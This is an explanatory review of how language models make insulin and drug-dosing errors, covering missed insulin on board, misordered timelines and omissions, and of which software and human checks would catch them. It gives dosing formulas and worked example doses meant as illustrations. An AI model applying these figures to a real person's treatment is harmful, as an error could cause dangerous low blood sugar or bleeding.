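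Insulin on board is an example. Suppose a caregiver forgets to mention an earlier dose on 10 of 100 occasions. A chatbot always warns about earlier insulin when the caregiver mentions it, but leaves out the warning a third of the time when the caregiver doesn't. Both therefore miss the dose on about 3 of 100 occasions. This is ten times as often as if the chatbot failed at the same overall rate but independently of the caregiver, when both would miss it about 3 times in 1,000. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows the caregiver study.

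A model can also repeat the judgement it is supposed to check. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, in which the model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first. A caregiver who proposes a dose and receives the same dose back may mistake the repetition for an independent second opinion.

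### What helps people notice

Training alone did not prevent the errors in the Pakistan trial. The difference between the groups was still large even though every participant had taken the course. Without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether the course helped. Amoei and colleagues also cite a 2014 trial, which did not involve AI advice, where cognitive forcing (making people stop and question their first impression) did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

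Explanations do not reliably help clinicians notice errors. In Jabbour's study, showing clinicians which parts of a chest X-ray the system had used did little to restore their accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to a system more when its advice is harder to check. Ease of checking may therefore matter more than how much the model explains, and a calculation that states the time and size of the last dose is easier to check than a paragraph about glucose patterns.

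There is better evidence for showing users how uncertain the model is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to see ChatGPT-5.1's advice either alone or with information about its accuracy. This information included the model's accuracy on a benchmark, to set expectations, and an accuracy rating for each case, with a traffic-light colour. Three of the six cases again contained deliberate errors. The physicians who saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

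The trial tested both additions together, so it does not show which one helped. Only the traffic light could point to a particular error, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case. But the light was based on an average rating from three other language models. If those models also failed to account for insulin on board, a dangerous dose could get a green light.

Deciding before seeing the model's answer may also help. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement first or work in parallel with the model, and treat disagreement as a warning. Someone asking about an insulin dose would first write down the last dose and their own estimate, then leave the estimate out of the question they give the model. They could then see any disagreement, but may still resolve it wrongly. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians recorded an answer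 first, yet when a source seemed to support the model's wrong answer, they abandoned a correct one in 15 of 23 cases.

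## Do the same failures appear outside diabetes?

Fluent but wrong clinical reasoning also appears outside diabetes. *CURE-Med* (2026), a study of medical questions in several languages, gave Qwen2.5 7B, one of the Oxford models, the case of a patient with a mild viral illness. The model wrote a coherent answer in Spanish that diagnosed an early lung infection, although the patient had neither fever nor trouble breathing.

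It is harder to say whether Luo and Zhu's four categories (invalid arithmetic, neglect of history, overdosing when unsure, and steps that contradict each other) describe clinical reasoning in general or only insulin dosing. Other researchers have sorted models' errors into categories that only partly match these.

### Changes during a hospital stay

In hospital treatment, as in insulin dosing, each decision depends on what has happened since the last one. *CLINICALMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 1,275 Chinese and 5,804 English cases, each divided into stages with new symptoms and results. At each stage, the models, which included GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, had to recommend tests, assess the patient and revise the treatment.

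The researchers then sorted 200 errors by hand into five types, the fifth being "other". The paper illustrates the main four with Chinese cases that DeepSeek V3 got wrong:

| Type of error | What went wrong in the example |
|---|---|
| Redundant tests and treatment | The plan for a feverish six-month-old had no antiviral drug |
| Missed small but critical changes | The model treated a nine-year-old's new symptoms but missed the disease behind them |
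| Wrong diagnosis | The model found an older man's prostate problem but missed his bronchitis |
| Reasoning that does not fit the patient | The model cited a throat swab that was not in a toddler's record |

The nine-year-old's case is the closest to a misread glucose trend. Doctors first diagnosed tonsillitis and an infected lymph node. The boy then developed red eyes, a "strawberry" tongue and a rash, and his C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, rose sharply from 11 to 47 mg/L. The model recommended ibuprofen or paracetamol, with eye and skin care. The researchers expected it to recommend immunoglobulin and aspirin, the standard treatment for Kawasaki disease, which inflames the blood vessels and can damage the heart. The record contained all the results, but the model treated the current symptoms and did not account for what the change meant.

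The example of redundancy doesn't fit its label, because the researchers' comment is about a missing drug. Hou and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the 200 errors, so the shares in their chart describe only that sample, not how often models make each kind of error.

Judging by the test scores, models seem to handle later treatment worse than first treatment. The score is the number of items that appear in both the model's plan and the reference plan, divided by the number that appear in either. On the English cases, Llama 3.3 70B scored 10.87% for the first plan and 5.74% for later ones. Hou and colleagues attribute the drop to records that grow longer and more repetitive. The references may also contribute, because GPT-4o wrote the one for the first plan, which clinicians then reviewed, while those for later plans came from the patient's record. A language model's plan may resemble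 another language model's plan more than it resembles one from a patient's record.

The score is also very strict. DeepSeek V3.2's later plans scored 5.28%, yet medical experts who rated its decisions on a sample of English cases gave it 9.0 out of 10. The change across stages is more informative than the low score. Most models' assessments of the patient improved over successive stages, while their treatment plans got worse. The insulin pump app test showed a similar gap, where a model correctly attributed the lows to earlier insulin but changed a different setting.

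Models can also stick to an early diagnosis despite later evidence against it. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) describes a patient with a smoking-related lung disease whose first scans and cell samples suggested cancer. The model in the study diagnosed cancer even though the lesion later shrank and a biopsy suggested a different diagnosis.

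### A cough that began before the drug

A model can get the order of events wrong even in a case a few lines long. *The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) describes a test by the physician Peter Farag. In the test case, a woman with asthma and recent weight gain started coughing two months ago. She later went for a check-up, forgot to mention the cough, and left with a prescription for enalapril, a blood pressure drug. The prompt told the model to find the trigger of the cough and to ask questions until it was confident.

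In September 2025, Farag tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the case of a woman who had a dry cough and took enalapril for her blood pressure. Enalapril is well known for causing a dry cough, but hers began before the first tablet, so the drug can't have triggered it. Farag's answer was silent reflux, in which stomach contents reach the throat without causing heartburn. All eight models blamed enalapril, and none asked a question. Some advised stopping the drug, which would have left her blood pressure untreated.

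Farag repeated the test on 13 models in March 2026:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Correct every time | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Sometimes correct | Grok 4.20 (beta) |
| Wrong every time | ChatGPT-5.2, ChatGPT-5 Thinking Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral's Le Chat Large 3, Qwen 3.5-Plus, Apertus, Heidi Evidence |

Grok runs several copies of itself that debate the answer, and Polevikov reports that it succeeded when one copy checked the timeline. The article also gives a success rate of 97.5% for debates longer than 33 seconds. That can't be right as stated, because it would require at least 40 long debates, and Farag ran only 40 debates in total, some of them short.

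The models had probably learned that a cause has to come before its effect. In the September test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the cough had begun before the first dose, but still attributed it to the drug. The familiar link between enalapril and coughing seems to have outweighed the dates, much as textbook settings outweighed people's own data in Street's pump test. With insulin, the same mistake would be to credit a 7 am injection with a fall in glucose that began at 6:30. That would make the insulin look stronger than it is and lead to doses that are too small.

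This is an informal test of a single case, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested. The prompt doesn't contain enough information to identify reflux, so a good answer would rule out enalapril and ask about other causes. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, found a related weakness in models up to GPT-5 and Grok 4. The models were good at naming a final diagnosis once the data were complete but struggled at the start of a case, when they had little information.

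### Harm from what models leave out

Researchers can also classify errors by their effect on the patient. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The cases cover ten fields, including endocrinology, the specialty that treats diabetes. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

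The latest version, from 2026, reports results for 20 general and medical language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The systems made severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. A system that recommends nothing would make a severe error in 37% of cases, so every system tested was safer than no advice.

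The share of omissions depends partly on how the researchers counted. Their automated grader often marked an action as omitted when the model implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. Omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models than in stronger ones, so the share may fall as models improve.

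Another benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), found a similar pattern. All six models scored higher for harm by omission (0.79 to 2.28 on average) than for harm by commission (0.61 at most). Claude Opus, which scored the answers, was also one of the six models and had the lowest omission score.

These results support the findings about insulin on board less than they seem to, because "omission" in NOHARM means leaving out an action. A model that fails to account for active insulin leaves out a fact, and as a result it recommends a dose it shouldn't. Under NOHARM, that dose would be an error of commission, and a missing warning about insulin stacking could be a separate omission.

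One NOHARM case resembles the diabetes error of overdosing when unsure. A patient with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immune therapy, and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro said another infusion would be reasonable with precautions. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and sending the patient to an allergy specialist.

### Drugs that act more slowly than insulin

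Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much of it causes bleeding. Its effect is delayed by days, compared with hours for insulin. Doctors adjust the dose using the international normalised ratio (INR), a standard measure of how slowly blood clots.

Part of the delay comes from the drug building up. *Compartment-driven Gaussian processes for uncertainty quantification of pharmacokinetic exposures* (2026) uses a typical elimination rate of 0.012 per hour, which gives a half-life of about 58 hours. After a day, e^(−0.012 × 24) = 0.75 of a dose is still in the body. If someone takes 5 mg a day, the amount in the body just after dose number *n* is

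amount = 5 mg × (1 − 0.75^*n*) ÷ 0.25

which climbs towards 20 mg, four times the daily dose.

The rest of the delay comes from the way warfarin works. *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) describes the steps in a warfarin simulator. The drug slows the production of clotting factors, the blood proteins that form clots, but the factors already in the blood keep working until the body clears them. Suppose production of one factor halves as soon as treatment starts, and the factor has a half-life of 60 hours, which is about right for prothrombin. Its level, as a percentage of normal, is then

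level = 50 + 50 × 0.5^(hours ÷ 60)

| Days since first dose | Warfarin in the body, just after that day's dose | Clotting factor level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 mg | 100% |
| 1 | 9 mg | 88% |
| 3 | 14 mg | 72% |
| 5 | 16 mg | 63% |
| 10 | 19 mg | 53% |
| Eventually | 20 mg | 50% |

On day 3, the clotting factor has fallen little more than halfway to its final level. A patient whose INR is still too low may already be on the right dose, and a doctor who raises the dose is stacking warfarin. The excess may not show in the INR until the following week. The real delay is longer than in the table, because production of the clotting factor falls gradually as the drug builds up.

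There is little evidence on whether language models allow for warfarin's delayed effect. In *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling* (Erkan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), four surgeons rated answers to 40 patient questions. ChatGPT-4o scored 4.38 out of 5 for scientific adequacy and Gemini scored 4.17. *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions* (Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 11 common questions about warfarin and similar drugs. A model could do well on both tests and still raise the dose too early, on day 3.

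*Knowledgeable Language Models as Black-Box Optimizers for Personalized Medicine* (2025) used GPT-4o mini's knowledge of warfarin to help choose a dose for each patient based on their characteristics. The model correctly wrote that one genetic variant usually calls for lower doses, but another of its statements was factually wrong. The task did not test whether the model could adjust a dose over several days.

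Software built for warfarin has done better on the timing problem. According to *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a review, Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on data from 19,719 hospital patients. The network used four days of doses and INR results to predict the INR on day 5, and was right 84.0% of the time at an outside hospital, against 81.9% for medical experts. *AI-WAR* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 624 people, reports that a warfarin management system increased the time patients spent in the target INR range. Both programs learned from sequences of doses and results, so their success is weak evidence about chatbots.

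Vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, raises a different timing problem. Doctors have traditionally measured its lowest level, just before the next dose. *Real-World Comparison of Trough- and Online-Bayesian-Calculator-Derived AUC0–24/MIC Target Attainment for Vancomycin Monitoring* notes that this requires a precisely timed sample. A chatbot given a vancomycin level without the times of the sample and the last dose therefore lacks essential information, as does one given only a glucose reading. The AI evidence in *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* is about specialised forecasting programs, which combine a mathematical model of the drug with a few measured levels. Levothyroxine (a thyroid hormone) and methadone (an opioid) build up over days or weeks, so they would be good drugs to test language models on.

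Hughes (2026), in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*, reports on a comparison that covers doses more broadly. Doximity, a clinical AI company, found that its new dose-checking tool outperformed general-purpose models. Because Doximity was testing its own product against competitors, independent researchers need to repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

### Matching the categories

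The Oxford categories match the other findings only loosely:

| Oxford category | Closest type in ClinicalMC | Example outside diabetes | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic hallucination | None | None in these studies | Arithmetic |
| Lack of temporal abstraction | Missed small but critical changes | Blaming enalapril for an earlier cough | Time |
| Aggressive dosing under uncertainty | Redundant tests and treatment | Repeating the nivolumab infusion | Missing information and attitude to risk |
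| Inconsistent internal reasoning | Reasoning that does not fit the patient | Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicting its own timeline | Logic |

Neglect of time has the clearest counterparts outside diabetes. Arithmetic errors are missing from the other lists, probably because diagnosis rarely requires calculation. They would presumably reappear in tasks that require it, such as working out a child's dose from body weight. The match in the bottom row is weak because a model that cites an imaginary throat swab contradicts the patient's record, but its reasoning steps may still agree with each other. The Oxford categories don't cover invented evidence or a lack of medical knowledge.

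A wrong answer alone often doesn't show which category applies. In the stacking example, a model that recommends 2 U instead of 0.5 U may never have received the earlier dose, which means information was missing. It may have received the dose and its time but treated the insulin as finished, which is an error about time. Or it may have tried to calculate the remaining insulin and wrongly got zero. Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If adding the earlier dose to the prompt corrects the answer, the information was missing. If the model still recommends 2 U but corrects it when told that 1.5 U is active, the error was about time or in the calculation, and the model's written steps may show which.

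### What a shared set of categories would need

To compare failures across fields, researchers would first have to agree on terms such as "omission", which can mean leaving out an action, a fact or a warning. Wu and colleagues compared 95 models with and without chain of thought and sorted faulty reasoning into hallucination, omission and incompleteness, but the last two are easy to confuse.

It is also unclear whether two people would sort the same errors in the same way, and neither the Oxford study nor ClinicalMC reports this. Wu and colleagues' NOHARM study found high agreement on whether an action was appropriate and whether a model recommended it. On actions that physicians judged clearly right or wrong, their three ratings fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time. The automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78).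 Deciding why a model made a mistake is harder, especially when one response contains several mistakes, as the Oxford 7B model's answer at 06:45 did.

Few studies report how often each type of failure occurs. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 738 classified failures. Poor choice of possible diagnoses accounted for 47%, and settling on a diagnosis too early accounted for 39%. However, a language model classified the failures, and a model that tends to miss timing errors in its own reasoning might also miss them in another model's.

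Even a reliable breakdown of errors by type could mislead without the total number of answers. Suppose that in 1,000 answers each, an older model makes 90 arithmetic errors and 10 timing errors, and a newer one makes 10 of each. Timing errors rise from 10% to 50% of all errors, although both models make them equally often.

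## Which checks catch these errors before a dose is given?

Repeating the calculation catches a misplaced decimal point but not an injection that was left out, because the arithmetic is correct without it. Different errors therefore need different checks, and several checks that sound thorough would miss the error in the 2 U answer from the stacking example.

### Recalculating the dose in code

Ordinary software can repeat every calculation a model writes. In the first Oxford example, it would reject the 7B model's 32.8 U at the opening formula.

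But redoing a model's calculations catches only arithmetic errors. The same model's circular formula for daily insulin would pass this check because its arithmetic is correct apart from rounding, and the 2 U answer would also pass.

In a stronger version, the software calculates the dose without using the model's formulas. It applies the standard correction formula to the person's own settings and insulin record, then compares the result with the model's dose. In the stacking example, it gets 0.5 U and rejects the model's 2 U. Many pumps have a calculator that applies this formula, so their users can enter the same glucose reading and compare the two doses.

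Software that has everything it needs to check a dose can also calculate it, so there is little reason to ask a language model for one. The model is more useful for turning a sentence such as "I had 2 units an hour ago and then a sandwich" into inputs for that calculation.

Recalculating a dose doesn't reliably catch errors when the settings are wrong. Software that mixed up the carbohydrate ratio and the correction factor, as seems to have happened with the Oxford study's reference dose, would approve corrections about four times too large for that child.

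The code can also contain bugs. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) examined a rewrite of the dosing algorithm in Trio, one of the open-source systems in Street's tests. It found that small bugs can add up and change the insulin dose, because dosing algorithms contain sharp thresholds. If a rule blocks insulin below 100 mg/dL, an error of 1 mg/dL can determine whether the patient gets a full dose or none. In simulation, the corrected rewrite was clinically equivalent to the original.

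### Comparing the answer with the record

Software can check every glucose reading a model quotes against the patient's record, as long as it matches the value and the time together. This check would have flagged many of the readings quoted in Street's April test of pump settings. It would have flagged few in his August test, where nearly every quoted figure was in the record but the recommendations still varied widely.

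The software catches more errors if it runs the comparison in reverse, listing every insulin dose that could still be active and flagging any the answer omits. For the Oxford child at 06:45, it would list four doses, none of which the 7B model mentioned. A model can still mention a dose without subtracting it, so this check works best alongside recalculation.

### Requiring recent doses and meals

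Neither check helps if nobody recorded the earlier insulin. Before giving an answer, an app can require the user to enter the size and time of the last rapid-acting dose and any food eaten in the past few hours. Users with nothing to report should have to enter "none" rather than leave a field blank. In the caregiver study, failures became very rare once the prompt mentioned a recent dose or meal.

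Ordinary software should enforce this rule, because models don't reliably decline questions they lack the data to answer. Cui and colleagues included 513 questions that glucose data alone could not answer, such as whether splitting insulin doses reduces the daily total. The models had to recognise these questions and decline them. Based on the paper's accuracy figures, Gemini 3.0 Pro failed to decline about one in eight, and GPT-5.2 about one in four.

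A required field can still contain a false entry, for example if one parent doesn't know that the other has already given insulin. A pump or connected pen that records doses automatically would reduce that risk. An approximate time is still useful. If the caregiver in the stacking example says the last dose was two hours ago instead of one, the calculation gives 1 U and glucose ends at 95 mg/dL.

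### Changing one fact

A developer can test whether a model uses a fact by changing that fact in the prompt and asking again. For example, adding 2 U of insulin on board should reduce the correction dose by 2 U, or to zero if it was smaller than that. The test works best with a high glucose reading, because otherwise a generally cautious model that recommends no insulin would pass without using the insulin on board.

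The table uses a target of 120 mg/dL and a true correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit. It compares the right dose with those from two imaginary faulty models:

| Test question | Right dose | Model that ignores insulin on board | Model that assumes a factor of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose 320, nothing on board | 4 U | 4 U | 8 U |
| Glucose 320, 2 U on board | 2 U | 4 U | 6 U |
| Glucose 370, nothing on board | 5 U | 5 U | 10 U |

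The model that ignores insulin on board fails when the 2 U on board are added, because its dose doesn't change. The model with the wrong factor passes that test because its dose falls by 2 U, but that dose is still three times too high. Raising glucose by 50 reveals the error, because the dose rises by 2 U instead of 1 U. A useful set of tests therefore changes each important fact separately.

The method also works for trends. In the earlier record that ended 140, 144, lowering the last reading to 136 should hardly change the dose, because the right dose is close to zero either way. A model that compares only the last two readings would cut its dose from 0.64 U to 0.16 U.

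Each version of the question needs several runs, because a single drop of 2 U is weak evidence if the dose varies by 1 U when the question stays the same. Passing the test shows only that the model can use the fact in that question, not that it will do so in a long conversation. An app could repeat the test on each real question and withhold the dose if it did not change when the fact did.

### Asking several times

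Asking the same question in several new conversations reveals unstable advice. If a model makes a particular error in 20% of conversations, the error will appear at least once in five conversations 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

The app should show every answer, not just the average. Suppose five attempts give 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 3.5 U. The average is 1.4 U, which matches none of the five answers and is almost three times the most common one.

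Wide variation between repeated answers is a good reason to disregard the advice, but answers can agree closely and still be wrong, as the sandwich estimates in Street's photograph test showed. A model that always leaves out insulin on board will be just as consistent.

### A second model that looks for the faulty step

A second model can try to find the first error in the reasoning. This is difficult because a mistake may look reasonable until later steps build on it. For example, a wrong daily insulin total can produce a believable correction factor, and only the final dose may look odd.

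*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method for finding faulty reasoning steps. A model judges whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and whether it supports the next one. Where the two judgements conflict, the model examines that part in smaller pieces. It then lists up to five suspect steps, rewrites each one and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

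In one example, about a ten-year-old boy with new type 1 diabetes, the planted error was an unsupported claim about the cause in step 2. The first obvious error came in step 5, which referred to "furosemide-producing beta cells" (beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a diuretic). An older method flagged step 5, while the new one flagged step 2.

The researchers tested 225 sound pieces of medical reasoning and 225 with a planted error. They compared their method with a single overall reading by the same model:

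| Model used as the checker | Sound reasoning passed, single reading | Sound reasoning passed, new method | First error found, single reading | First error found, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.7% | 71.1% | 17.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.9% | 72.4% | 27.1% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.6% | 86.7% | 11.6% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.3% | 48.9% | 44.9% | 42.2% |

The new method found more errors with three of the four models, but it also rejected sound reasoning more often with those three. Suppose 20 of 100 insulin answers are wrong. At the rates for Qwen2.5 32B, the checker would find the fault in 8 of them and raise false alarms about 23 of the 80 right answers. About three in four warnings would be false, so users might soon ignore them.

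These figures may understate how well the method detects faulty reasoning, because a rejection didn't count if the checker identified the wrong step. Newer models might also do better. On school mathematics problems, the same method found 68% to 81% of first errors, so it may be more useful for checking calculations than diagnoses.

A missing step is harder to catch. Each line of the 2 U answer follows from the one before, and Wang and colleagues did not test for omitted facts. A checker for insulin advice would need a specific instruction, such as to list every recent dose and show where the calculation subtracts it.

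### Human review

A person can add facts that no record contains, such as a planned run or a stomach illness. But the studies of lay readers and doctors suggest that human review is less reliable for catching errors in fluent text.

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* reports that human evaluation found over 90% of the explanations from LLM-T1D, a language-model insulin controller, consistent with the sensor data and with good teaching practice. In one example, the controller gives no insulin at 165 mg/dL because of a "fast downward trend", and the explanation is called "outstanding" in the evaluation. The earlier readings are listed as 150, 130 and 200. If they run newest first, as in another LLM-T1D example, glucose fell from 200 to 130, then rose to 150 and 165. If they run oldest first, it jumped from 130 to 200 before falling to 165. Neither order shows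 a clear downward trend, although giving no insulin may still have been sensible with 1.5 U of insulin already on board.

In the other example, glucose is 210 mg/dL and rising an hour after a meal, and the last insulin dose was two hours ago. The controller gives 1.5 U, and its explanation never mentions the earlier dose. The evaluation rates this reasoning as "clinically sound". The meal may have justified the dose, but a reviewer should look for this kind of omission.

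Reviewers can also check a system's answers before it goes into use. In the counselling study with UK specialists, Guo and colleagues had diabetes clinicians repeatedly review draft answers and used their comments to improve the instructions. This can remove recurring faults, but it does not replace checking each dose.

### Letting the model choose the calculation but not perform it

Some designs prevent certain errors by having code do part of the model's work. In CGM-Agent, which Cui and colleagues built to answer questions about glucose data, if someone asks about time in range last weekend, the model turns "last weekend" into dates and selects a function. Code on the user's device then runs the function. The model receives only the result, not the individual readings, and puts it into words.

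This removes arithmetic errors and invented readings, but the model can still select the wrong calculation. Without the step that first clarifies the question, the best model's accuracy on real users' questions fell from 88% to 82%.

Vague wording remains a problem because "this afternoon" might mean noon to 5 pm or 1 pm to 6 pm. The difference hardly matters for average glucose, but an insulin total that starts at 1 pm would leave out an injection at 12:30. CGM-Agent states the period it used so the user can correct it.

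In a small extension with insulin and carbohydrate records, Gemini 3.0 Flash got 99.8% of values right on 132 questions. A similar design could give a dose calculator records of recent insulin doses and meals. Cui and colleagues deliberately kept CGM-Agent from giving dosing advice, so its accuracy applies only to describing past data.

### LLM-T1D and its fixed safety layer

In LLM-T1D, a language model proposes an insulin dose, and a fixed safety layer checks it before the pump acts. The developer trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to imitate a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Software converts the sensor and pump data into a prompt that includes a trend label and the insulin on board, and the model responds with a dose and an explanation.

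The layer applies two main rules. One caps total insulin on board by reducing any dose that would push it over the limit. The other blocks all insulin beyond the background supply when glucose is nearly low and falling fast, for example below 100 mg/dL and falling by more than 2 mg/dL per minute. If a separate detector finds that the explanation contradicts the dose, the system switches to a low background rate and alerts a person.

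In the stacking example, 1.5 U is still active, so a layer that limits insulin on board to 3 U would cut the proposed 2 U correction to 1.5 U. Glucose would end at 70 mg/dL instead of 45, which is much safer but still well below the target of 120. But the same person needs 4.3 U for a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, so a 3 U limit would leave ordinary meals short of insulin. A limit high enough for that meal would let the 2 U correction through unchanged.

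The reported results look good at first. The table shows time in range and the share of simulations that failed, meaning that glucose fell below 40 or rose above 600 mg/dL. Its bottom row comes from an earlier paper by Hettiarachchi (2024) on G2P2C, a reinforcement-learning controller that also predicts glucose and plans ahead:

| Controller | Adults, time in range | Adults, failures | Adolescents, time in range | Adolescents, failures |
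|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment, told about meals | 69.78% | 0.35% | 70.23% | 0.00% |
| Reinforcement-learning "expert" | 69.12% | 2.79% | 63.72% | 4.93% |
| LLM-T1D with Qwen3 8B | 71.30% | 1.70% | 64.10% | 1.60% |
| LLM-T1D with Llama 3.1 8B | 73.50% | 1.60% | 64.33% | 1.48% |
| G2P2C, from the earlier paper | 72.69% | 1.62% | 64.33% | 1.48% |

In adults, the Llama version failed less often than its reinforcement-learning teacher (1.60% versus 2.79%) but more than four times as often as standard treatment (0.35%). The last comparison is uneven because standard treatment received a carbohydrate estimate 20 minutes before each meal and LLM-T1D did not. Still, a person who announces meals would have been safer with standard treatment.

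The source of the figures is a more serious problem. A note under the LLM-T1D table describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites Hettiarachchi's paper. The rows for standard treatment and the "expert" are identical to rows in that paper. The Llama row for adolescents is also identical to the paper's G2P2C row, including the standard deviations and two risk scores. In adults, the Llama version's two average risk scores equal G2P2C's medians.

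The failure rates also don't fit the LLM-T1D experiment as described. Ten adolescents with 100 simulated days each make 1,000 runs, and 1.48% of 1,000 is 14.8, which isn't a whole number of failures. Hettiarachchi ran 15,000 simulations per age group, and 1.48% of 15,000 is exactly 222. The adolescent result therefore appears to come from G2P2C, not a language model.

The claimed improvement over the teacher is doubtful too. According to the text, the teacher included G2P2C's prediction and planning, but the "expert" row shows the plain version without them. G2P2C itself failed in 1.62% of adult runs, almost the same as the 1.60% reported for Llama. The paper also does not report how often the safety layer intervened. The design is still worth considering, but these results are not good evidence that it works.

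### The Bari hybrid controller

In *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026), Lops, Ramdan and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Bari gave a language model a smaller role. They combined a reinforcement-learning controller with advice from Falcon-RW-1B, a small language model. When the controller is most uncertain, the advice counts for 60% of the insulin rate. When the controller is confident and its rate is close to the advised one, the system uses the controller's rate. In all other cases, it averages the two rates.

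The controller receives insulin on board, but the language model receives only glucose, announced carbohydrate and the time of day. The system therefore relies most on the adviser with less information when the controller is least certain. The model's training doses came from a simple formula with some random noise added:

dose = 0.05 × (glucose − 100)

The formula applies a correction factor of 20 mg/dL per unit to everyone, which by the 1800 rule fits a person who uses 90 U of insulin a day. It also ignores carbohydrate, even though the training prompts included it. In the stacking example, it gives 6 U at 220 mg/dL, when the correct dose is 0.5 U.

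A fixed safety layer then restricts the combined rate. It stops insulin below 90 mg/dL, limits it to 1.2 U/h between 90 and 110, and allows the rate to change by at most 0.03 U per minute at each three-minute step. In 20 simulated days for each of ten adults, the results were:

| Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Insulin per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone, all adults | 71.8% | 5.3% | 49.6 U |
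| Hybrid, all adults | 86.0% | 2.4% | 56.9 U |
| Conventional feedback controller, all adults | 59.2% | 22.7% | 20.7 U |
| Reinforcement learning alone, adult 5 | 72.7% | 0.3% | 56.9 U |
| Hybrid, adult 5 | 74.2% | 11.3% | 56.2 U |

The average improved substantially, but adult 5's time below 70 mg/dL rose from a few minutes to about 2.7 hours a day. The safety layer stopped new insulin at 90 mg/dL but could not remove what the pump had already delivered. Total insulin barely changed for this patient, so dose timing is the likely cause.

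Lops and colleagues acknowledge that some of the average gain may come from the extra insulin. The comparison was also undemanding, because they trained the reinforcement-learning controller for only 7,680 steps, while Hettiarachchi used 800,000, and left the conventional controller on the simulator's default settings. The insulin totals are puzzling because the conventional controller used about a third as much insulin as the hybrid but reached nearly the same average glucose.

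### Forecasting the effect of each dose

Fixed limits work poorly against insulin stacking because they respond only to current conditions. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested software that forecasts glucose for each likely dose and penalises doses that lead to unsafe levels. It treats a forecast below 80 mg/dL as unsafe, to leave a margin for error. In simulated patients, it raised time in range by 13–14% for two of the stronger reinforcement-learning controllers. The study did not test language models.

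The forecast has to cover enough time. With a two-hour forecast, the check would pass the second 2 U dose in the stacking example, because glucose is still on target at that point. The forecasting network must also have learned that insulin lowers glucose. The network that Emerson and colleagues studied had not learned this reliably.

Two choices by Kwon and colleagues would need care with a language model. Their penalty makes a risky dose less likely but does not forbid it, and they turn off the forecast between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors there caused too many corrections. Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule blocks all insulin and gives carbohydrate.

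### The checks on the Oxford child at 06:45

The printed record of the nine-year-old's glucose and insulin is detailed enough to work out what most of these checks would have done. Any reasonable dose limit would stop the 32.8 U that the 7B model calculated at 05:00. The two answers at 06:45 are a harder test of these checks.

Glucose was 96 mg/dL when the 7B model recommended 2.84 U/h. Recalculation would give no correction, because 96 is below the target of 105. LLM-T1D's lockout would also block the dose, because glucose had fallen by 30.14 mg/dL in 15 minutes, or 2.01 mg/dL per minute, just above the rule's threshold of 2. If the rule used the previous hour instead, the fall would be 1.45 mg/dL per minute and the lockout would not apply. The Bari layer, which its developers tested on adults, would allow 1.2 U/h, about three times the child's likely background rate.

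The 72B model raised the rate from 2.5 to 3.0 U/h after citing a rise from 112 to 125 mg/dL. The lockout would not block the increase, because glucose is above 100 and rising. The Bari layer allows far more insulin above 110, and an increase of 0.5 U/h is well within its limit on changes. A limit on insulin on board would probably pass the dose too, because the previous two steps and the new one total about 1.9 U, less than the 2.1 U this child would need for a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrate at the 500 rule's ratio.

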